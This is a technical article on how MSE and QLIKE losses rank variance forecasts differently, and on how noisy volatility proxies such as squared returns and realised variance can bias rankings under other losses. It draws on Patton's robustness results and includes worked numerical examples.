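# Choosing a loss function for evaluating point forecasts: why MSE and QLIKE can rank the same models differently

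## Forecasting a variance that is never observed

A loss function turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. To compare two forecasting models, an analyst averages each model's penalties over many periods and ranks the model with the lower average first. This requires knowing the outcomes, but the variance of a financial return is never observed, even after the return itself is known. Analysts therefore score variance forecasts against a noisy proxy.

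Banks and investors use variance forecasts to price options, choose portfolios and measure risk. Two of the most common losses in the large literature comparing forecasting models are mean squared error (MSE) and QLIKE, which is derived from the formula for the normal distribution. Because the true variance is never observed, forecasts are evaluated against a noisy proxy. Andrew Patton (2011), in *Volatility forecast comparison using imperfect volatility proxies*, worked out which losses are "robust", meaning that noise in the proxy does not change their expected ranking of forecasts. MSE and QLIKE are both robust, but they can still rank the same two models in opposite order.

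### The target and the proxy

Write a day's return as r = σz. What people know the evening before fixes σ, and z is a random draw with mean zero and variance one. The target is σ², the conditional variance: the expected squared return given what is known beforehand. (Strictly, a variance measures spread around the mean. Over a single day the predictable part of a return is so small that the literature usually sets it to zero.)

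Each day gives only one draw of z. If a stock falls 2%, that could be an ordinary draw on a turbulent day, with σ at 2%, or a rare draw on a calm one, with σ at 0.8%. The return alone isn't enough to tell which. If σ never changed, averaging over many days would recover it, but volatility rises and falls in clusters, and the models are meant to forecast those changes.

So analysts use a proxy, an observable but imperfect measurement of the target. The condition they impose on it is conditional unbiasedness. Patton and Sheppard (2007), in *Evaluating Volatility and Correlation Forecasts*, write it as

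E[proxy, given yesterday's information] = σ²

and assume nothing further about the proxy's accuracy. The word "conditional" matters here. Imagine a proxy that equals the stock's long-run average variance every single day. Over twenty years its errors cancel, yet it is too high in every calm spell and too low in every crisis, and anyone could have known that in advance. A conditionally unbiased proxy has errors that average to zero in calm and turbulent spells alike.

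The squared daily return passes, because the expected value of r² is σ² times the expected value of z², which is one.

### Three proxies and their noise

The squared return is a noisy measurement of the variance even though it passes that test. If z is normal, z² has mean one and variance two, so the error in r² has variance 2σ⁴ and a standard deviation about 1.4 times the target. The squared return is below 0.45σ² on half of all days and above 3.8σ² on one day in twenty. The error variance is larger when returns have fat tails, rising to 5σ⁴ for a Student's t distribution with six degrees of freedom.

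For years, researchers regressed squared returns on volatility forecasts, found that the forecasts explained almost nothing, and concluded that the models were of little use. Andersen and Bollerslev (1998), in *Answering the Skeptics*, showed that the low scores were mostly due to this noise in squared returns. Over 260 weekdays, a standard model explained 4.7% of the variation in squared returns for the Deutschmark against the dollar, and 2.6% for the yen. They calculated that even a perfectly specified model with the same parameters should explain only 6.4% and 9.6%.

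Their simulation of the Deutschmark rate shows how poorly the squared return measures the day's true variance. The squared return had a mean squared error of 1.138, while the variance of the true daily variance was only 0.166. The model's forecasts had a mean squared error of 1.221 when compared with squared returns, but only 0.084 when compared with the true variance.

Realised variance (RV), the sum of squared returns over short intervals within a day, is a less noisy proxy for the day's variance than the squared daily return. Patton (2007), in *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies*, the working-paper version of the 2011 article, computed the noise in RV in a deliberately simple setting, where returns have zero mean, prices do not jump and volatility is constant within each day. If the day is divided into m equal intervals, each interval's return has variance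 σ²/m, so its square has error variance 2σ⁴/m². The m errors are independent, so the error variance of RV is 2σ⁴/m. The squared daily return is the case m = 1, with error variance 2σ⁴.

An older proxy uses only the day's highest and lowest prices, which many markets have recorded for decades. The range is the log of the high minus the log of the low. In Patton's setting, the expected square of the range is 4 log 2 times σ², or about 2.77σ², so dividing the squared range by 4 log 2 gives an unbiased proxy, the adjusted range. Its error variance is about 0.41σ⁴, which the 2σ⁴/m formula also gives for an RV from roughly five intraday returns. Andersen and Bollerslev simulated currencies that trade around the clock and found the range more accurate than this, about as accurate as an RV from two- or three-hour returns.

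| Proxy | Error variance | Standard deviation of the error, relative to σ² |
|---|---|---|
| Squared daily return | 2σ⁴ | 141% |
| Adjusted range, squared | 0.41σ⁴ | 64% |
| RV, 13 half-hour returns | 0.15σ⁴ | 39% |
| RV, 78 five-minute returns | 0.026σ⁴ | 16% |

A New York Stock Exchange trading day has 13 half-hour intervals or 78 five-minute intervals. In the formula, the noise shrinks toward zero as the intervals get shorter, but real prices move in ticks and bounce between the bid and the ask, which contaminates the sum at very short intervals. Patton and Sheppard report that half-hourly returns are generally thought to be free of this problem, but five-minute returns are not. Patton adds that most assets have no reliable high-frequency data. The range also has a limitation, because its divisor, 4 log 2, depends on the assumed price process.

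When volatility changes within the day, many authors redefine the target as the expected integrated variance, which is the variance expected to accumulate between one close and the next. Patton's results still hold as long as RV is unbiased for this target.

### Running a comparison

To compare two models, an analyst needs a series of forecasts from each, a series of proxy values and a loss function. Each forecast uses only what was known the day before. After each day ends, the analyst computes the proxy and uses the loss function to compare each model's forecast with it. The analyst then averages each model's losses over all the days and ranks the models by their averages.

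Call the proxy x and the forecast h. The two losses for a single day are

MSE: (x − h)²

QLIKE: x/h − log(x/h) − 1

where log is the natural logarithm. Both are zero when the forecast equals the proxy and positive otherwise. MSE here works on variances; applying the same formula to standard deviations gives a different loss. Three days of made-up numbers are enough to see the machinery run:

| Day | Proxy | Forecast A | Forecast B | Squared error A | Squared error B | QLIKE A | QLIKE B |
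|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.193 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.072 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 9 | 0.007 | 0.095 |
| Average | | | | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.091 | 0.032 |

Model A ranks first by MSE and model B by QLIKE. These three days aren't evidence about any real model, but published comparisons use the same arithmetic over thousands of days.

Readers of that literature will also meet QLIKE in another form, log h + x/h. The two are close relatives:

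log h + x/h = [x/h − log(x/h) − 1] + log x + 1

The extra term, log x + 1, depends on the proxy but not on the forecast. It adds the same amount to both models' losses each day, so it cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other. In the example, the average losses become 2.054 for A and 1.995 for B, and the difference is still 0.059.

The percentage difference between two models' average losses depends on which form of QLIKE is used. A's average loss is nearly three times B's in the normalised form, which is zero for a perfect forecast, but only 3% higher in the other. A claim that a model "cuts QLIKE by 10%" therefore means little unless the reader knows which form was used. *Information Flow and Market Risk* (2026), a study of eleven stocks, explicitly warns against mixing the two and stores both. The warning is useful because current practice varies. *Structured SDEs for Realized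 GARCH* (2026) uses log h + x/h, while *Sparse Tree-Based Aggregation for Time Series Regressions* (2026) uses the normalised form.

### Where QLIKE comes from

MSE needs little introduction, since it is the default loss for forecasts of almost anything. QLIKE started out as a way of fitting models. If a return is normal with mean zero and variance h, the log of its probability density is

−½ (log 2π + log h + r²/h)

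Multiplying the normal log-likelihood of a zero-mean return r with variance h by −2 and dropping the constant gives log h + r²/h, which is QLIKE with the squared return as the proxy for variance. Anyone who fits a variance model by maximum likelihood under normality is therefore minimising QLIKE on past data. Econometricians do this even when they know that returns are not normal. They then call the method quasi-maximum likelihood, which gives QLIKE its name.

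In *ARCH Models*, a survey of variance models, Bollerslev, Engle and Nelson found the case for squared error "much less clear" for variances than for means. One of their objections was that MSE does not specially penalize a forecast of zero or below, which makes no sense for a variance. They listed several alternatives, including the loss implicit in the normal likelihood, which was already used to fit models. In *A Comparison of Volatility Models*, Hansen and Lunde (2001) used this loss under the name QLIKE, along with MSE and five others, to compare 330 models. They also replaced the squared return in the QLIKE formula with a volatility estimate from intraday data.

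Other fields use QLIKE under different names. In signal processing, the normalised form is called the Itakura–Saito distance and measures how far apart two spectra are. Statisticians minimise twice the normalised form, which they call the gamma deviance, when they fit gamma regressions, a standard tool for positive, skewed data.

### The usual contestants

A handful of simple models turn up in nearly every comparison, either as candidates or as the benchmark to beat.

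- A rolling window forecasts tomorrow's variance as the plain average of recent squared returns, for instance the last 60.
- RiskMetrics, an industry standard, takes 94% of the previous forecast and adds 6% of the latest squared return, so that old days fade gradually instead of dropping out all at once.
- GARCH(1,1), short for generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity, has the same two ingredients plus a constant, and estimates all three weights from the data, which normally lets the forecast drift back towards a long-run level.
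- HAR, the heterogeneous autoregressive model, is a regression of realised variance on its own averages over the past day, week and month.
- Log-HAR is the same regression on the logarithm of realised variance, with a conversion back at the end.

These simple models are hard to beat. In Hansen and Lunde's comparison on exchange-rate and IBM data, the best of the 330 models did not forecast significantly better than GARCH(1,1). *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) still uses HAR and Log-HAR as the benchmarks when testing nine large pre-trained forecasting networks on 50 assets.

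### Two losses, two winners

Patton's illustration is more convincing than the made-up example above, which has only three numbers, because it uses real data. It compares a 60-day rolling window with RiskMetrics on 2,500 daily forecasts of the variance of IBM's stock return, from January 1994 to December 2003. The proxies are the squared daily return and realised variance from 65-minute, 15-minute and 5-minute returns.

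The rolling window has the lower average MSE and RiskMetrics has the lower average QLIKE with all four proxies. The MSE differences are small enough to be due to chance. The QLIKE differences are statistically significant at the 5% level for all three versions of realised variance, and at the 10% level for the squared return.

Choosing a better proxy does not remove the conflict, and neither does using only theoretically justified losses, since MSE and QLIKE are both among them. *GNAR-HARX Models for Realised Volatility* (2025) recommends reporting the two together for a more balanced assessment. An analyst who followed that advice with the IBM forecasts would have reported a slight, uncertain advantage for the rolling window under MSE and a fairly clear one for RiskMetrics under QLIKE, on the same ten years of data.

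## How MSE and QLIKE score a single error

Noise in the proxy complicates any real comparison, including the IBM one. To isolate the effect of the losses, suppose that x in the formulas is the true variance, known at the end of each day. MSE and QLIKE can still rank two models differently because they penalize the same error very differently.

### Difference and ratio

MSE scores an error as (x − h)², which depends only on the difference between the outcome x and the forecast h, while QLIKE uses x/h − log(x/h) − 1, which depends only on their ratio. A forecast of 2 when the variance is 1 has the same squared error as a forecast of 101 when the variance is 100. The QLIKE penalty is 0.193 for the first forecast, which is double the variance, and 0.00005 for the second, which is 1% too high.

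Patton proved that, apart from constants that don't affect rankings, MSE is the only robust loss that depends only on the difference between the forecast and the outcome, and QLIKE is the only one that depends only on their ratio. QLIKE is therefore the only robust choice for an analyst who thinks about errors purely in percentages.

For small errors, the two losses have a simple relationship. Write u for the relative error, (h − x)/x, so that u = 0.1 means a forecast 10% too high. Then

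MSE = x²u²

QLIKE = 1/(1 + u) + log(1 + u) − 1 ≈ u²/2

QLIKE is about half the squared relative error, while MSE is the squared relative error multiplied by the square of the variance. A forecast that is 10% too high has a QLIKE of 0.0044 (the approximation gives 0.005) whether the variance is 1 or 100. Its squared error rises from 0.01 at a variance of 1 to 100 at a variance of 100, a factor of 10,000.

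The approximation also works on the log scale. Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho (2026), in *Deployment-Side Adaptiveness in Multi-Horizon Volatility Forecasting*, write QLIKE as exp(e) − e − 1, where e is the log of the outcome minus the log of the forecast. For small e this is about e²/2, so QLIKE is nearly proportional to squared log error. They trained neural networks to forecast log realised variance for 20 stocks, up to 30 days ahead, and compared several ways of producing forecasts from each trained network. Choosing among these by squared log error did not consistently improve QLIKE. The discrepancy must come from errors too large for the approximation to hold.

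QLIKE has no units because it depends on a ratio. *Information Flow and Market Risk* points out that the normalised form stays the same when an analyst annualises both the outcome and the forecast. MSE changes with the units. Switching returns from decimals to percentages multiplies variances by 10,000 and MSE by 100 million. For a single asset, this doesn't affect how models rank, since every model's loss grows by the same factor.

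Averaging squared errors over several assets with equal weights doesn't give the assets equal influence on the ranking. *Forecasting Global Equity Volatility* (2026) weights the losses of eight stock markets equally and measures squared errors on the volatility scale, where the target is a standard deviation. If one market is twice as volatile as another and the percentage errors are the same, the more volatile market contributes four times as much to the average. On the variance scale, it would contribute sixteen times as much.

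The same thing happens over time within one asset. *Forecasts Comparison* (2026), a blog post with worked code, simulates 2,000 days, 30 of which have a variance 50 times the usual level. The forecast has the same typical percentage error, about 20%, every day. Those 30 days are 1.5% of the sample and produce 96% of the total squared error. Their expected share of normalised QLIKE is only 1.5%, because the percentage errors are no larger on those days than on any others. (The post reports 46% for QLIKE, but that figure uses the log h + x/h form, measured from its average. Most of the variation in that form comes from the level of the variance and has nothing to do with forecast errors.)

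### A calm day and a turbulent day

This weighting can reverse a ranking over just two days. Suppose the true variance is 1 on a calm day and 100 on a turbulent one. Model A forecasts 3 and 95, and model B forecasts 1.1 and 80.

| Day | True variance | Forecast A | Forecast B | Squared error A | Squared error B | QLIKE A | QLIKE B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1 | 3 | 1.1 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.432 | 0.004 |
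| Turbulent | 100 | 95 | 80 | 25 | 400 | 0.001 | 0.027 |
| Average | | | | 14.5 | 200.0 | 0.217 | 0.016 |

A scores much better by MSE, and B scores much better by QLIKE. Under both losses, B is better on the calm day and A is better on the turbulent day. The overall rankings differ because the turbulent day counts more under MSE and the calm day counts more under QLIKE.

Under MSE, the turbulent day decides the result. A's squared error is 375 lower than B's on that day and only 3.99 higher on the calm day. Even if A had forecast 20 on the calm day, twenty times the truth, its average loss would still have been lower than B's. Under QLIKE, the calm day decides the result because A's forecast is three times the truth, while B's worst forecast is 20% too low. B's loss is 0.428 lower than A's on the calm day and 0.026 higher on the turbulent day.

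Real samples contain many more calm days than turbulent ones, which helps B, but B would need 94 calm days like this one for every turbulent day to have the lower average MSE. Reversing the QLIKE ranking would take 17 turbulent days for every calm one.

### Forecasts that are too low and too high

QLIKE also penalizes under-prediction more than over-prediction of the same size, whereas MSE penalizes both equally. If the true variance is 1, forecasts of 0.5 and 1.5 both have a squared error of 0.25. Their QLIKE penalties are 0.307 and 0.072, so the penalty for the low forecast is more than four times as large.

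Part of that gap arises because 0.5 is a bigger miss than 1.5 in proportional terms. For a loss based on ratios, it is fairer to compare a forecast of half the true value with one of double the true value. A forecast of 2 has a QLIKE of 0.193, still well below the 0.307 for a forecast of 0.5. *Forecasting Global Equity Volatility* also compares proportional errors, describing a larger penalty for underprediction than for "comparable proportional overprediction".

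The next table compares forecasts that are too low and too high by the same factor, for a range of error sizes. The true variance is still 1, so a forecast that is too low by a factor of 4 is 0.25, and one that is too high by a factor of 4 is 4.

| Factor | QLIKE, too low | QLIKE, too high | Squared error, too low | Squared error, too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.0047 | 0.0044 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 |
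| 2 | 0.307 | 0.193 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.61 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 9 |
| 10 | 6.70 | 1.40 | 0.81 | 81 |

QLIKE is nearly symmetric for small proportional errors but very asymmetric for large ones. For a given outcome x, the penalty grows roughly in line with x/h as the forecast h falls toward zero, but only with the logarithm of h as the forecast rises. A single forecast close to zero can therefore dominate the average loss.

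MSE penalizes errors of the same size equally in either direction, but when two forecasts are off by the same factor, it penalizes the one that is too high more, the opposite of QLIKE. A variance forecast can't go below zero, so when the true variance is 1, a forecast that is too low has a squared error of at most 1, while the squared error of a forecast that is too high has no limit. Pollok (2025), in *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample*, describes QLIKE as partly solving the problem of a few large observations dominating the average, but as more sensitive to forecasts that are too low.

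This asymmetry can reverse a ranking on a single day. If the true value is 1, a forecast of 0.6 has a lower loss than a forecast of 1.5 under MSE (0.16 versus 0.25) but a higher one under QLIKE (0.156 versus 0.072).

It also explains a large disagreement between the two losses in *GNAR-HARX Models for Realised Volatility*, which forecasts the variance of ten stock indices over about 16 years. One of its benchmarks is HAR with an extra predictor, implied volatility, which is the market's expectation of volatility inferred from option prices. Adding this predictor improved average QLIKE from −8.5785 to −8.5831 but made the MSE more than 15,000 times larger. (The QLIKE values are negative because the study uses log h + x/h and the variances are far below 1.)

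The model's large errors were concentrated around 17 March 2020. The day before, the VIX, the implied-volatility index for the S&P 500, had closed at a record 82.69, far above anything in the recent data used to fit the model. The model forecasts the logarithm of variance, so when a forecast was too high, converting it back to variance greatly magnified the error.

A single extreme forecast can have almost no effect on average QLIKE. Ten indices over 16 years give about 40,000 forecasts. If one of them is 1,000 times too high, its QLIKE penalty is 5.9, which adds about 0.00015 to the average, far less than the 0.0046 improvement from adding implied volatility. The squared error of the same forecast is about a million times the squared variance, large enough to dominate the MSE of the whole sample.

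### Does QLIKE favour forecasts that are too high?

*GNAR-HARX Models for Realised Volatility* is right that QLIKE tends to favour positively biased forecasts over negatively biased ones of equal size, as the forecasts of 0.5 and 1.5 show. Pollok makes the broader claim that QLIKE rankings "incorrectly favor positively biased forecasts". That doesn't follow, because comparing a forecast that is too high with one that is too low doesn't show that a forecast with an upward bias beats one without.

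If the forecaster knew x in advance, the best forecast under QLIKE would be h = x, because the loss is zero there and positive everywhere else. When x is uncertain, any forecast will sometimes be too low, so one might expect forecasting slightly high to reduce the average loss.

It doesn't. Let the outcome have mean m, and use the log h + x/h form of QLIKE. The expected loss is

m/h + log h

and its derivative with respect to h is

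(h − m)/h²

The derivative is negative when h is below m and positive when h is above it, so the expected loss is lowest at h = m, as it is under MSE. This holds for any distribution of outcomes with mean m, however skewed.

For example, suppose the variance will be either 1 or 3 with equal probability, so the mean is 2. In the normalised form, a forecast of 2 has an expected QLIKE of 0.1438. Raising the forecast by 10%, to 2.2, increases this to 0.1482. Lowering it by 10%, to 1.8, increases the expected loss slightly more, to 0.1496.

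QLIKE's asymmetry does not push the best forecast upwards. For a single outcome x, the slope of QLIKE with respect to the forecast h is (h − x)/h². Raising the forecast slightly therefore reduces the loss when the outcome is above the forecast and increases it when the outcome is below, in proportion to the distance between them. The divisor h² is the same for every outcome, so the gains and losses balance exactly when the average error is zero. The slope of MSE is 2(h − x), which balances at the same point.

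QLIKE alone doesn't favour forecasts above the mean, but adding a penalty for forecasts that are too low can make it do so. *Risk-Sensitive Specialist Routing for Volatility Forecasting* (2026), which scores competing models on their recent performance, adds a penalty to QLIKE that applies only when realised variance exceeds the forecast. Expected QLIKE is flat at h = m, so raising the forecast slightly above m barely increases expected QLIKE but reduces the expected extra penalty. The best forecast under the combined loss is therefore above the mean, which may be what a risk manager wants.

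Inflating forecasts does improve QLIKE in one situation, which may be part of why the misconception survives. Suppose the true variance is always 1, and a model randomly forecasts 0.5 on half the days and 1.5 on the other half. Its forecasts are right on average but wrong every day, and its average QLIKE is 0.189. Multiplying every forecast by 4/3 gives 0.67 and 2, and the average QLIKE falls to 0.144, because the loss on the low forecasts falls by more than the loss on the high forecasts rises.

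Under MSE, the same model improves when its forecasts are lowered instead of raised. Multiplying every forecast by 0.8 reduces its average squared error from 0.25 to 0.20. Both adjustments help only because they offset some of the random variation in the forecasts. They don't show that QLIKE rewards forecasts that are too high or that MSE rewards forecasts that are too low, since a model that forecasts 1 every day has zero loss under both.

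## How a noisy proxy can make the worse forecast win

Under MSE and QLIKE, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is the conditional mean of the proxy, which equals the true variance if the proxy is conditionally unbiased. Many other reasonable-looking losses lack this property. With squared returns as the proxy, some of them give a lower average loss to a forecast of half, or three times, the true variance than to the true variance itself.

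### Absolute error and the median

Suppose the true variance is 1 every day, returns are normal and the proxy is the squared return. One forecaster knows the variance and always forecasts 1. A second always forecasts 0.455, and a third always forecasts 0.05. The table gives their expected losses, using the log h + x/h form of QLIKE.

| Forecast | Absolute error against the true variance | Absolute error against the squared return | MSE against the squared return | QLIKE against the squared return |
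|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the truth) | 0 | 0.968 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.455 | 0.545 | 0.857 | 2.30 | 1.41 |
| 0.05 | 0.950 | 0.962 | 2.90 | 17.00 |

Absolute error, |x − h|, ranks the three forecasts correctly when x is the true variance. When x is the squared return, it ranks the forecast equal to the true variance last, behind even a forecast of one-twentieth of that variance. MSE and QLIKE still rank all three correctly when x is the squared return.

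The reversal happens because the forecast that minimizes absolute error depends on how often the outcome falls on each side of it. Lowering a forecast slightly, say by 0.01, reduces the loss by 0.01 on nearly every day when the outcome is below it and increases the loss by 0.01 on every day when the outcome is above it, regardless of how far away the outcome is. With normal returns, the squared return is below the true variance on 68% of days, so a forecaster who starts at the true variance of 1 can reduce the average loss by forecasting lower. This works until the forecast reaches the median, where half the outcomes are on each side. Under MSE, the same change in the forecast affects the loss more when the miss is large, and the average loss is lowest at the mean.

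Absolute error can favor the worse forecast because squared returns are heavily skewed, with many small values and a few very large ones, and their median is only 0.455 times their mean. If the proxy were symmetric around the true variance, its median and mean would be equal and this problem would not arise.

The same thing happens when the variance changes from day to day. Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 days of squared returns from a GARCH model whose long-run variance is 1. A "statistician" forecasts the true conditional variance each day, an "optimist" always forecasts 5, and a "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. The pessimist's average absolute error is 0.96 and the statistician's is 0.97. A fourth forecaster, who knows both the true variance and how the forecasts will be scored, forecasts 0.455 times the true variance and has an average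 absolute error of 0.86.

The pessimist beats the statistician only slightly, but does so with forecasts that contain no information about which days will be turbulent. The two differ clearly in squared error, which is 5.07 for the statistician and 7.61 for the pessimist.

### Squared error on standard deviations

Replacing absolute error with squared error doesn't solve the problem if the analyst first takes square roots. Many researchers prefer to compare standard deviations, partly because taking roots shrinks the largest values. With the squared return as the proxy, the loss is

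(|r| − √h)²

Write s for √h. The expected loss is then

E(r²) − 2s E|r| + s²

The derivative of the expected loss with respect to s is 2s − 2E|r|, which is zero at s = E|r|. The best variance forecast is therefore h = (E|r|)². For a normal return, E|r| is √(2/π) times σ, or about 0.80σ, so the best forecast is 2/π times the true variance, about 0.64σ².

Using another proxy x changes the size of the shortfall but not its direction. The best forecast is (E√x)², and since the variance of √x is E(x) − (E√x)², this equals

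σ² − Var(√x)

Any noise in the proxy pushes the best forecast below the true variance. Redefining the target as the standard deviation doesn't help. Although the squared return is an unbiased proxy for the variance, the absolute return is on average 20% below the standard deviation, even when returns are normally distributed.

### Best forecasts from a quarter of the truth to six times the truth

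Patton motivates the 2011 article with similar calculations for the losses that volatility researchers commonly used. The next table gives the forecast, as a multiple of the true variance, that minimises each expected loss when the proxy is the squared return. The last column is for fatter-tailed returns from a Student's t distribution with six degrees of freedom.

| Loss | Formula | Best forecast, normal returns | Best forecast, Student's t |
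|---|---|---|---|
| Squared log error | (log x − log h)² | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Absolute error | \|x − h\| | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Squared error on standard deviations | (√x − √h)² | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| MSE | (x − h)² | 1 | 1 |
| QLIKE | log h + x/h | 1 | 1 |
| Absolute proportional error | \|x/h − 1\| | 2.36 | 2.73 |
| Squared proportional error | (x/h − 1)² | 3.00 | 6.00 |

The median forecast minimizes expected absolute error whether the error is measured on variances, standard deviations or logarithms, because taking roots or logs doesn't change which outcomes lie above the forecast.

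The forecast that minimizes expected squared log error is lower than the best forecast under the other loss functions, because very small returns produce very large log errors. Suppose σ is 2% and the forecast equals the true variance. If the stock moves by 0.02%, the squared return is one ten-thousandth of the variance and the penalty is 85. If the stock moves by 6%, or three standard deviations, the penalty is only 4.8. Under normality, a move of 0.02% or less happens on about two trading days a year. A lower forecast reduces the penalty on those days.

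Squared proportional error goes wrong in the opposite direction. Its expected value, when the true variance is 1, is

E(x²)/h² − 2/h + 1

which is lowest at h = E(x²), the fourth moment of the standardised return, or kurtosis. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and 6 for this Student's t, so fatter tails double the best forecast. With normal returns, forecasting the truth costs 2 and forecasting three times the truth costs 0.67. As the forecast rises further, the loss climbs back only towards 1. Every forecast above the truth therefore beats the truth, even one that is a million times too high.

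Absolute proportional error has a best forecast above the truth because dividing by h gives large outcomes extra weight. Gneiting shows that the best forecast is a weighted median, in which each outcome counts in proportion to its size. With normal returns, half of the total of all squared returns comes from days with values below 2.366σ², and the other half comes from the 12% of days above it. (Patton's 2.36 and 2.73 are approximations fitted to simulations. The weighted median for the Student's t distribution works out at about 2.82.)

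Researchers use the name "percentage error" for two losses with opposite biases. Patton notes that some call |x/h − 1|, which divides by the forecast h, the mean absolute percentage error, but the loss that Gneiting calls absolute percentage error divides by the outcome x. When the outcome is a squared return close to zero, any ordinary forecast has a huge percentage error under Gneiting's definition, so the best policy is to forecast almost zero. In Gneiting's simulation, the statistician's average absolute percentage error is 258,000, while a forecast of 0.0000000001 every day scores 1.00.

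Rescaling the proxy can undo these biases, but choosing the right divisor requires knowing the whole distribution of returns. For normal returns, dividing the squared return by 0.455 puts its median at the true variance, so absolute error rewards the right forecast. If returns instead followed the Student's t distribution in the table, the best forecast after the same correction would still be about 25% too low. MSE and QLIKE, by contrast, need only an unbiased proxy.

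### Which way the bias goes

Patton's working paper gives a general rule for why some losses reward forecasts that are too low and others reward forecasts that are too high. Write the loss as L(x, h) and the proxy as the true variance plus noise with mean zero and variance V. A second-order approximation to the expected loss is

E[L(x, h)] ≈ L(σ², h) + ½ V × L″(σ², h)

where L″ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the proxy, a measure of curvature. The first-order term drops out because the noise averages to zero. Noise therefore adds an extra penalty to every forecast, and the size of the penalty depends on the curvature.

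If the loss function's curvature in the proxy is the same for every forecast h, noise adds the same amount to every forecast's expected loss and the ranking doesn't change. If the curvature increases with h, noise adds more to the loss of high forecasts, so the forecast with the lowest expected loss is below the true variance. If the curvature decreases with h, that forecast is above the true variance. Patton states this rule in terms of the sign of the third derivative of the loss, taken twice with respect to the proxy and once with respect to the forecast.

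| Loss | Curvature in x | As h rises, the curvature | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 2 | stays the same | equal to the true variance |
| QLIKE | 0 | stays the same | equal to the true variance |
| Squared error on standard deviations | ½ √h / x^(3/2) | rises | too low |
| Squared log error | 2(1 + log h − log x)/x² | rises | too low |
| Squared proportional error | 2/h² | falls | too high |

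For squared proportional error, the approximation is exact because the loss is quadratic in x. If the true variance is 1 and there is no noise, the correct forecast of 1 has no loss and a forecast of 3 has a loss of 0.44. Using a squared return with error variance 2 as the proxy adds 2/h² to the expected loss, which is an extra 2 for the forecast of 1 and 0.22 for the forecast of 3. The expected losses are then 2 and 0.67, so the worse forecast ranks first.

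Noise raises the MSE too. In the first table, it raises the MSE from 0 to 2 for the true variance and from 0.30 to 2.30 for the forecast of 0.455. Both increase by 2, so the difference between them is unchanged.

The rule requires the loss to be smooth and the third derivative to have the same sign for all variances and forecasts. It doesn't cover the absolute-error losses, which have a kink where the forecast equals the outcome. The median argument applies to those instead.

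### How much a better proxy helps

Since the extra penalty is proportional to V, a more accurate proxy should reduce the distortion. Patton calculated how much smaller it becomes with the adjusted range and with realised variance from 13 half-hour or 78 five-minute returns. The entries are again the best forecasts as multiples of the true variance.

| Loss | Squared return | Adjusted range | RV, half-hour returns | RV, five-minute returns |
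|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared log error | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Absolute error | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Squared error on standard deviations | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| MSE and QLIKE | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Absolute proportional error | 2.36 | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| Squared proportional error | 3.00 | 1.41 | 1.15 | 1.03 |

With five-minute returns, the best forecast under every loss is within 3% of the true variance. With half-hour returns, it can be off by up to 15%, and forecasts with even larger errors can still beat the true variance. Under squared proportional error with m intraday returns, the best forecast is 1 + 2/m times the true variance. With half-hour returns, any forecast up to 36% too high has a lower expected loss than the true variance. With five-minute returns, the limit is about 5%.

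These figures, like the noise calculations for the three proxies, are for zero-mean returns with no jumps and constant volatility within the day. Patton and Sheppard simulated more realistic price processes. According to Patton, two of these processes produced biases that mostly differed from the table only in the second decimal place, but a third, in which two factors drive volatility, produced much larger biases. Using five-minute data therefore doesn't guarantee that the distortion is negligible.

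Whether a distortion changes a ranking also depends on how close the competing forecasts are. In *On Loss Functions and Ranking Forecasting Performances of Multivariate Volatility Models* (2009), Laurent, Rombouts and Violante studied this for covariance matrices, which contain the variances and covariances of several assets. They simulated prices from a known process so that they could compute the true ranking of a set of GARCH models, then made the proxy less accurate by using fewer intraday returns. Losses vulnerable to noise still ranked the models correctly when the proxy was accurate enough. The more similar the models were, the more accurate the proxy had to be.

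They then compared 16 models on the euro, pound and yen against the dollar. Under a vulnerable loss, as the proxy got worse, inferior models overtook models that had beaten them with a more accurate proxy. An analyst with only daily returns for those currencies would have had no sign that the ranking was wrong.

### Why researchers used these losses

Researchers mostly adopted these losses to deal with outliers. From the early 1990s, many worried that a few extreme days were determining the results of their comparisons, so they often added or substituted losses that are less sensitive to large observations, such as absolute or proportional error.

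This remedy plays down the extreme days, which carry much of the information about the variance. Even when returns are normally distributed with constant variance, the largest 5% of squared returns account for 28% of their average. These are valid observations, and a loss that plays them down rewards forecasts that understate the variance. A loss that resists outliers in this way is therefore not "robust" in Patton's sense.

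Studies that used several of these losses often found that the best model changed with the loss. Patton cites Lamoureux and Lastrapes (1993) and Hamilton and Susmel (1994), among others, and argues that the distortions explain the conflicting results. This is persuasive for studies based on squared returns. If one loss is lowest on average for forecasts of less than half the true variance and another for forecasts of three times the true variance, a model that tends to forecast low will do well under the first and badly under the second. The distortions can't be the whole explanation, since MSE and QLIKE can also rank models differently and neither has this bias.

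Hansen and Lunde (2006), in *Consistent ranking of volatility models*, had already shown that substituting squared returns for the true variance can make an inferior model come out as the best, and that the probability of this mistake approaches one as the sample grows. A larger sample brings each model's average loss closer to its expected value, which is lower for the wrong model. In the absolute-error example, the forecast of 0.455 beats the truth in roughly 85% of 21-day months and more than 99.9% of 250-day years.

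They also found that the mistake cannot occur when the curvature of the loss with respect to the proxy does not depend on the forecast. Patton's rule for the direction of the bias builds on this condition.

Regressions can have the same problem. Analysts often rank forecasts by R², the share of variation in the proxy that a regression on the forecast explains. When the regression uses the proxy itself, noise lowers R², as Andersen and Bollerslev found, but doesn't change how the forecasts rank. Hansen and Lunde showed that noise can change the ranking when the analyst takes logarithms of both the proxy and the forecast, another common way to reduce the influence of outliers.

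Pollok still reports absolute error alongside squared error and QLIKE, while acknowledging that realised variance is noisy. Absolute error is a legitimate choice for forecasting the median of realised variance. But when it is used to judge which model forecasts the variance best, it can favour a model simply because its forecasts are low.

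## The losses whose rankings survive noise

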